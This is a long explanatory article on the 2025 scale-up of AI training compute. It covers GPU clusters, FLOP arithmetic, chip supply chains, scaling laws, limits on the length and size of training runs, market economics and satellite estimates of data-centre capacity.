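# The 2025 scale-up of AI training compute and the economics of buying GPUs

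## Training runs, chips and the companies involved

In the 2025 scale-up of AI training compute, the leading AI companies went from training models on tens of thousands of specialised chips to building single sites that held 100,000 or more. OpenAI trained GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, on roughly 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the lower figure of 20,000 and a training time of 90 to 100 days. By March 2025, the Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, held 200,000 newer chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Each of those chips is about three times as fast as an A100, so the site's peak speed was about thirty times that of the cluster used to train GPT-4.

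Spending kept rising afterwards. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, puts worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at arbitrary values. The training program feeds a passage through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word or word fragment with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is the continuous computation that repeats this step many thousands of times to produce one model.

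Pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, uses a huge collection of text, code and often images. In reinforcement learning, which comes after it, the model makes many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem, a checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outsiders know little about how much compute this later stage takes. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series of 2024, Epoch AI assumed it took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

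The final run produces the model a company releases. Before that, the company does smaller experiments, rehearsals that engineers call derisking runs, and training attempts that fail. R&D compute includes the compute used for all of these and for the final run.

Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. A lab's total chip count is therefore a poor guide to the size of its biggest training run, because about half of the chips may be serving customers and many of the rest may be running experiments.

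### Accelerators and clusters

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying large matrices, which are tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company first developed for computer graphics. Others include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. When deciding whether an unfamiliar chip counted as an accelerator, Pilz and colleagues looked for circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, support for the short number formats common in AI training, and very fast memory. Fast memory matters because arithmetic units sit idle when data arrive late. Top-end chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place right beside the processor.

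A model the size of GPT-4 is far too large to train on one chip. Patel and Nishball estimate that training such a model can need 10.8 terabytes of memory just for its parameters and the running totals that the training program keeps about them. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes, so holding this data alone would take 135 of them. Speed is a harder limit than memory, since a single H100 working at a realistic pace would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat GPT-4's training run.

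Accelerators are therefore grouped into clusters, on networks fast enough for them to work on one job. The boundary of a cluster is partly a matter of convention. Pilz and colleagues considered counting the chips in one building, on one campus, within a few miles, or at any distance so long as they could train a model together. They chose the campus because fast links often join neighbouring buildings and public reports almost never describe the network in enough detail to apply the looser definitions. This choice leaves out training across several campuses, which Google and OpenAI have both done. Industry usage is similar. Patel and Nishball note that "a 100,000-GPU cluster" generally refers to a campus, because in mid-2024 no single data-centre building had the roughly 150 megawatts of spare power that such a cluster needs.

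### The arithmetic of a 100,000-chip run

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are similar. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training in 2024, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers.

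Training runs fall well short of the theoretical peak on a chip's specification sheet, because chips wait for data from memory, for messages from other chips and for repairs. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the institute fills gaps in its database of models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. Patel and Nishball reported in 2024 that labs were reaching up to 40% with 16-bit numbers and 35% with 8-bit ones.

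The size of a run is then the product of four quantities:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds

For 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation over 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the larger cluster could complete a run about 15 times as large in about the same number of days, or repeat GPT-4's training in roughly a week.

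Across Epoch AI's typical range of utilisation, the result varies from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The number format matters more. Patel and Nishball assumed 8-bit arithmetic for the same 100 days and got 6 × 10²⁶. The GPT-4 figure is the least certain part of the comparison, because OpenAI never published it and Epoch AI based its estimate on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration. Epoch AI therefore labels the estimate "speculative", meaning that the true value may be up to 31 times higher or lower. Its estimates for later runs are consistent with this arithmetic. It puts xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Grok 4, the largest run on its list of key findings, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

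A second method counts the operations the model requires, regardless of the hardware. Passing one word fragment through an ordinary language model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, so the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of fragments in the training data. Epoch AI prefers this method where a developer has published both numbers, because it doesn't require guessing the utilisation, but the leading American labs mostly publish neither.

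Companies own chips of several generations and makes, so analysts usually add them up in a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as 2.3 H100s on this scale, and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one.

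The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. AMD's MI300X has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but SemiAnalysis found it less useful for large-scale training, largely because of its software. Nvidia's H20 has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but its memory is so fast that it performs about as well on some inference work. Pilz and colleagues cite both cases as reasons not to treat theoretical performance as a measure of usefulness.

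### The chain of companies

Chips pass through several firms before a lab can train on them.

| Link | Examples | What it sells | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory | Chip designers |
| Chip manufacturer | TSMC | Processors made to order, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit | Chip designers |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (with Google), Amazon | Accelerators or design work; Google and Amazon install most of their chips in their own data centres | Server builders, cloud companies |
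| Server builders | Supermicro, Dell, Foxconn | Complete machines and racks | Cloud companies, labs with their own sites |
| Hyperscalers | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Computing capacity of every kind | Labs and other businesses |
| Neoclouds | CoreWeave, Nebius | Mainly AI computing capacity | Labs, hyperscalers |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Subscriptions and paid access to models | Consumers, businesses |
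| Investors | Share funds, banks, bond buyers | Capital, in return for shares or interest | Any of the firms above |

Money flows from investors and customers through AI labs and cloud providers to Nvidia, then to TSMC and the memory makers. A shortage at any point in the supply chain holds up the rest. In 2024, Epoch AI identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on chip supply.

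The links in the table overlap. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and owns a frontier lab, and about half of its machine-learning compute goes to that cloud business. Meta is large enough to count as a hyperscaler but has no cloud division. It uses its chips for its own lab and for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest hyperscalers (Meta and the four in the table) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

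The chain can also be longer than the table allows. According to a report recorded in Epoch AI's cluster database, Oracle was leasing the cluster at Abilene, Texas, and subleasing it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. In such cases Nvidia sells to a cloud company or a server builder, and the lab that wanted the chips does not appear among Nvidia's customers. But Nvidia wrote in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) identifies the company as very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

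### How a lab obtains chips

The most direct way to get GPUs is to buy them, as xAI did for Colossus. Meta also owns most of the GPUs it uses. The owner decides what runs on the machines and avoids paying a cloud company's margin, but must pay the full price upfront, even to train a single model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run cost only $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity.

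Under a lease, the lab makes regular payments to operate another company's chips for a fixed term. This spreads out the cost, but the lab still has to provide a building, electricity and staff.

Renting from a cloud company also removes those tasks, and the two largest independent labs both do it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 added CoreWeave and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. They seldom pay by the hour. OpenAI reportedly holds most of its capacity on long contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years. Labs can also rent from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models.

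A lab can also have its own chip designed. Google has used TPUs since 2015 and develops them with Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs have the computing power of almost four million H100s. Having its own chip lets a company avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but the design costs make sense only if it will use a very large number of chips. Other companies can use some of these chips without designing their own. Cottier and colleagues noted in 2024 that TPUs were not for sale, though Google's cloud customers could rent some of them, and Anthropic trains on both TPUs and Trainium.

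### Where the evidence comes from

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have, what they paid for them or what a run cost. Silence keeps rivals uncertain, and a hyperscaler that uses its chips in-house has little to gain from announcing them. Pilz and colleagues identified 500 systems through company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches, and estimate that these represent 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found nearly half of the H100s that Meta reportedly had and none of Apple's.

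Published numbers need checking. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* describes Colossus as 200,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues think that about 50,000 of those were H200s, a later version. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted another 30,000 or so of the newer GB200s. Supermicro sponsored an early published tour of the site, Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*.

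Most of the evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own gap. Researchers can use scaling laws, the measured relation between compute and model quality, to estimate how large a run is worth attempting, but not who has attempted one. They can use satellite images and building permits to estimate a site's power supply, and from that how many chips it has, but they can't see what the chips are working on. Engineers publish real failure rates and utilisation figures, but only for the runs their employers let them describe. Cost models depend on assumed chip prices, and suppliers' accounts give total sales but not the price any one lab paid. Public rental prices are mainly for short hires, whereas labs sign contracts for years at private rates. The labs' own accounts include actual spending but don't separate final runs from everything else. Financing contracts often state what a company may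 spend over many years, which can differ greatly from what it does spend.

Comparisons between labs have all of these problems too, and two respectable sources can give quite different answers. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Press reports of the two companies' cloud bills for that year put Anthropic's at 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it may pay less for Amazon's and Google's chips, its many Trainium2 chips may do less computing per watt than OpenAI's Nvidia chips, or the two figures may use different accounting.

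## Theory: how large a training run should be and who can afford it

Researchers planning a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP first train many small models, because a full-size trial would cost as much as the run itself. They measure how the results improve with size and extrapolate using formulas known as scaling laws. These formulas are the closest thing the field has to a theory of how large a run is worth attempting.

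### Scaling laws

The formulas predict a model's loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%, for the right token.

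In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed power laws. Multiplying the parameters, the data or the compute by a fixed factor cut the loss by the same percentage each time, provided the other inputs were not in short supply. The loss fell as N^−0.076 for parameters, D^−0.095 for data and C^−0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. They advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model and little into more data. Many large models of the next two years had well over 100 billion parameters but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

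Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. These two penalties make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can lower. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

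Training compute C is about 6ND, so for a fixed C, a larger model (N) must train on less data (D). The loss at each C is lowest when N scales as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties in the loss formula then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the 2022 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154, so ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70, a cut of about 30%.

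The exponents also imply that a lab should enlarge its model and its data at roughly the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

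Researchers have since revised the exponents. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the 2022 paper's fitting program had stopped too early and that the paper had rounded β too coarsely. The new fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the 20 used to train Chinchilla, whereas the published formula implied about 70. Another fit, in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), puts β higher still.

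| Fit | α | β | Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% | 49 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 37% | 33 times |

All three fits use the same experiments, so the threefold spread in the last column comes from the fitting alone. Extrapolation adds more uncertainty, because a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 500 times as much compute as Chinchilla, which was much larger than the runs behind the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than other methods. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas into one that extrapolated better in most of the paper's tests.

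Labs also depart from Chinchilla's proportions on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a lab with many users saves money by training a small model for longer. Meta reportedly trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount.

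### What the loss leaves out

With the 2024 values, a well-proportioned run of GPT-4's estimated size (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would end at a loss of about 1.90. A run with fifteen times the compute (3 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would end at about 1.87, which at first looks like a tiny improvement. No amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.82.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small change in it can hide a large change in ability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of elementary arithmetic. Few tokens depend on it, but a model has to learn its rules to predict them.

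Small improvements also compound over long tasks. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a multi-step task in which the model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 138 at 0.5%. This improvement raises single-step accuracy only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of the tasks a customer can give the model at the same success rate. Halving the error rate means halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute on the 2022 exponents.

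No comparable law exists for revenue. Fogelson and colleagues say revenue is the measure that most needs study, because companies can keep enlarging their training runs only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for them. The 2020 and 2022 laws also cover only pretraining on a fixed body of text, not reinforcement learning, which can take a model beyond imitating people.

### Why growth has to come from more chips

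The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and how long they run. Perfect engineering could at most double or triple utilisation, and improvements in peak speed depend on chip designers. A lab can therefore scale up a run mainly by using more chips or training for longer.

*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains why lengthening runs is a poor way to keep increasing training compute. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget for chips and must finish by a certain date. If it waits before buying, it gets better chips but has less time to use them. If hardware improves continuously at a rate g per year, a short delay of dt years raises the speed the lab can buy by a fraction g·dt. It also shortens a run of L years by a fraction dt/L. The gain and the loss balance when L = 1/g.

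The original estimate of g for hardware alone was 0.28, which gives a best length of 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and a lab largely commits to its methods when the run starts. Including that progress reduced the best length to 1.2 years. Epoch AI has since updated the inputs to 1.35 times a year for hardware price-performance and 3 times a year for methods. These give g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.40 and a best length of 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

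Algorithmic progress has the largest effect on the best length for a training run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of its rate, ranging from about 2.8 to 4 times a year, which would put the best length between nine months at the slowest rate and seven at the fastest.

Epoch AI found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 leading language models released after 2020. If that trend continues, runs will reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so labs would then need more chips to sustain that growth.

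The formula implies only a loose limit on the length of a run, however. For the same money, a run of half the best length gets 82% as much effective compute as one of the best length, and a run of twice the best length gets 74%. A lab that overruns by a few months wastes little money, but it can't keep increasing compute by lengthening its runs. Stretching a 100-day run to 8.6 months multiplies its compute by 2.6, and that gain is available only once.

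The derivation assumes that the lab buys its chips, that it works to a deadline and that progress is smooth. It fails for a small renter, who does better to wait and then rent many chips for a short time. Labs seldom have that option for their largest runs, which occupy much of a cluster that the lab has on a multi-year contract. Adding newly bought chips in the middle of a run removes the reason to wait for a bigger budget, but not the reason to wait for better methods. If a series of leading models came from runs of well over 14 months, that would be evidence against the argument.

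### The limit from moving data between chips

More chips help only while each chip has enough arithmetic to do. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled the point at which adding chips stops helping a three-month training run.

A training program can give different chips different passages of text, different slices of each matrix, or different layers of the model. Each chip's piece gets smaller as more chips share the work. Multiplying two square matrices with d numbers on a side takes about d³ operations but requires moving only about d² numbers, so smaller pieces require more data movement per operation. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices of about 900 on a side before its arithmetic takes as long as its memory traffic. The links between chips are slower than the memory inside them, so the pieces must be even larger for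 the arithmetic to take as long as the traffic between chips.

A lab can give each GPU a larger piece of work by increasing the batch, which is the set of tokens the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Beyond a critical size, extra tokens barely improve the adjustment. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this critical size grows only as the sixth root of training compute. The model's layers also limit how much work can run in parallel, because each layer needs the output of the one before.

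In a simulation of H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and at 35% utilisation it would take about seven million H100s.

Latency sets a harder limit, which adding chips cannot raise. Each matrix multiplication, including the communication it needs, takes at least about 9 microseconds. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 of them in sequence for each weight update, which takes 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for about 2.2 billion updates. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The total compute, 6ND, is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

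These figures are rough because they depend on the square of the ratio between batch size and number of layers. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that batch size can grow with about the cube root of compute. If that holds for the largest runs, the drop in utilisation would come at 3 × 10³³ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸. Much faster links between all the chips, combined with delays a tenth as long, would instead move it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. The model leaves out chip failures, so real clusters should do somewhat worse.

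Labs will probably run out of money before they reach the hard limit. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than $1 trillion. Labs can test the theory on smaller runs. If utilisation held steady well past 10²⁸ FLOP on similar hardware and batch sizes, the theory would be wrong.

### Training as a fixed cost

Below those limits, the size of a lab's largest run depends mainly on how many chips it can pay for. A run is a fixed cost, meaning it costs the same whether the finished model serves a thousand people or a billion. A company with more revenue therefore spends a smaller share of it on the same run.

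Two hypothetical labs each spend $1 billion on a training run and half their revenue on serving users. The larger has revenue of $20 billion, so it has $10 billion left after serving users and $9 billion after the run. The smaller has revenue of $2 billion, so the run uses up the $1 billion it has left. A run with ten times the compute would cut reducible loss by 30% and cost $10 billion. If both labs chose that run instead, the larger would break even and the smaller would lose $9 billion. The smaller lab could keep competing only if investors covered the shortfall in the hope of later growth.

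Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that such economies of scale may push the market towards a few firms. Economies of scope add to the pressure, since one general model can serve many kinds of customer. *AI monopolies*, the journal Economic Policy's summary of the study, warns that the market for the most advanced models "may become extremely concentrated". It also says that AI companies have growing incentives to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

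The market of 2024 was instead close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more sale, leaving nothing to pay for training. In a September 2023 draft, Korinek and Vipra had described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its rivals. Just over a year later, they counted 16 labs with models that had surpassed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of serving users.

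Fixed costs can therefore hurt the leaders as well as protect them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemic, makes the most extreme version of this argument, claiming that models anyone can download drive prices down to running costs while compute and staff remain enormously expensive.

The two outcomes are compatible, because ruinous price competition can drive out all but the firms with the richest backers. xAI's model ranked third within 17 months of the company's founding, which Korinek and Vipra cite as proof that outsiders could still enter if they were "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though few founders can raise as much money as Elon Musk did.

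The case for concentration depends on the assumptions that the cost of a competitive run will keep rising, that customers will pay more for a better model, and that rivals can't copy the result cheaply. This case would look weak if new labs kept joining the top group and retaining customers while the cost of a leading run rose.

### Whether cheap models catch up

Gundlach and colleagues dispute the assumption that outspending competitors gives a developer a lasting lead in quality. They compare a frontier developer, whose training spending grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and methods that improve by a factor of 2.8, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year for the meek developer and about 14 for the frontier developer.

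Each developer's reducible loss is proportional to effective compute raised to the power −0.155. If both start with the same reducible loss, the gap between them peaks after a little over three years, at 24% of that starting loss. It falls to 10% after ten years, although the frontier developer is then spending about 340,000 times as much, and to 4% after fifteen years. With Kaplan and colleagues' flatter law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

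After ten years, however, the meek model's reducible loss is about seven times the frontier model's, and the ratio keeps growing. If errors per step fall in proportion to reducible loss, the frontier model can complete tasks about seven times as long as the meek model can.

Fogelson and colleagues, including those who made the original argument, turned this difference into a general result. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the gap eventually closes. On a measure without a ceiling, it generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Task length grows much faster than that. Chess shows how the choice of measure matters. The best programs may keep improving, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players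 has no reason to pay for more computing power.

The evidence in the 2025 paper is thin. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model available with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, had shrunk markedly. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They also doubted that their argument would hold for reinforcement learning, or for competitive settings where a slight edge decides who wins.

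The argument depends on better methods spreading between labs. If leading labs keep their discoveries secret, cheap models catch up more slowly, though Fogelson and colleagues note that they still catch up in the long run as long as some shared progress continues. That may be too late to matter to a business. A lab that earns back its costs while the gap is wide does not need the gap to last, and where only the best model wins the contract, even a tiny lead is enough.

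It would count against the theory if the gap on ordinary, bounded tasks stayed wide for many years while shared methods kept improving. Investors can learn more from what customers pay. If most customers choose last year's quality at a much lower price, larger runs give only a temporary advantage. If they keep paying a premium for the newest model, spending on compute can protect a leader's position even as test scores converge.

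## Outside measurements of the 2025 clusters and training runs

Outside researchers measure companies' data centres to find out which companies can attempt very large training runs. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city and turns it into heat. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

### How to measure a data centre from outside

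Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute finds and examines sites for its database of AI data centres. Analysts hear of a site through news reports, company announcements or social media, then search for it in satellite images. They look for rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Free, low-resolution images are enough to date land clearing and the completion of roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images that show details of 30 centimetres or less.

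Documents provide some of the information that images can't. Diesel generators pollute, so builders normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Generators are becoming a less reliable guide to a site's power demand, because the largest sites increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand. Utilities and grid operators also report large new requests for power, as the Memphis utility did for xAI's second site.

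The main technique is to estimate power from cooling. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a statistical model that relates a unit's capacity to visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their combined cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

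Analysts then work out IT power, the electricity that the servers and network can draw. Total facility power, which includes cooling, is higher. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that total facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers and 1.4 times for other companies.

The data centre at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, shows how the rest of the estimate works. It has eight similar buildings. For one of them:

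1. Six sources, including the substations, the chillers and direct reports, put total facility power between 139 and 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147.
2. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe, the company that built the site, reported 103.
3. A GB200 chip needs about 2.2 kilowatts with its share of the server and network, judging by figures SpaceX has published for a cluster of the same chips. So 103 megawatts can run about 47,000 of them.
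4. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, which gives roughly 119,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI assumes 50,000 chips per building and arrives at 127,000. The same calculation gives 115,000 with the lowest of the six power figures and 157,000 with the highest.

Few sites have six sources. Across the database, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, or between 71 and 140 megawatts for an estimate of 100. The cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but the analysts had also tuned the model on those cases, so some of the agreement comes from the tuning. Choosing the wrong type of cooling can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.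 The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

Even an accurate power estimate is a poor guide to computing capacity unless the analyst also knows which chips the site uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power but only 81,000 H100-equivalents. Per megawatt, that is less than 40% of the capacity at Abilene. If the chips are undisclosed, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

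Outsiders can't fully check Epoch AI's or SemiAnalysis's work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for analysing satellite images, and SemiAnalysis sells its model privately to companies.

### Growth from 2019 to early 2025

Pilz and colleagues built the best public series for the years before the satellite database, using their data on 500 AI supercomputers. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

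| | Growth per year | Leader in January 2019 (Summit, a US government machine) | Leader in March 2025 (xAI's Colossus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 27,648 | 200,000 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia H100 and H200 |
| Total 16-bit speed | 2.5 times | | More than 50 times Summit's |
| Power, including cooling | 2.0 times | 13 megawatts | About 300 megawatts |
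| Hardware cost, in 2025 dollars | 1.9 times | About $200 million | About $7 billion |

Power use grew more slowly than computing speed because each new generation of chips did more arithmetic per watt. Better cooling and power conversion contributed little, since the losses from both were already small.

Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The fastest company systems got faster by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for government and university systems. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the speed of Colossus. The shift to company ownership may have been larger than the dataset shows, because governments are more open about their machines than companies are.

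The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of world capacity, which affects some of these results more than others. A single missing system could noticeably change a country's share. The growth rates depend only on the largest machines, but Pilz and colleagues found just half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. They also expect one in ten of their cost figures to be off by more than a factor of three. The shift to private ownership is large enough that errors of this kind would not change the finding.

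If the trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. So far the largest sites have grown faster than those trends. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that since mid-2024 the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record power every ten months.

### From Colossus to Colossus 2

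xAI says it installed the first 100,000 H100s of Colossus in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92. In Epoch AI's series of record-holding sites, Colossus reached 100,000 on 2 September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025. These dates are 168 days apart, so xAI may have started counting the 92 days some time after the first half opened. The previous record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska.

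Microsoft and Meta were building on the same scale in 2024, though less visibly. Microsoft's site at Goodyear, Arizona, had an estimated 58,000 H100-equivalents in January 2025 and 210,000 by September. A second Microsoft site, Project Osmium, had about 150,000 for OpenAI by March. Meta installed 129,000 H100s in existing data centres, which Epoch AI originally placed at Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. An industry expert familiar with the project corrected this in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which lowered the planned final size of Prometheus from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million.

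In June 2025 the record passed to New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon had installed Trainium chips for Anthropic equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or around 450,000 chips if they were all Trainium2s. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta took the lead in October with 370,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle and Prometheus then overtook each other several times before Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, passed both in June 2026.

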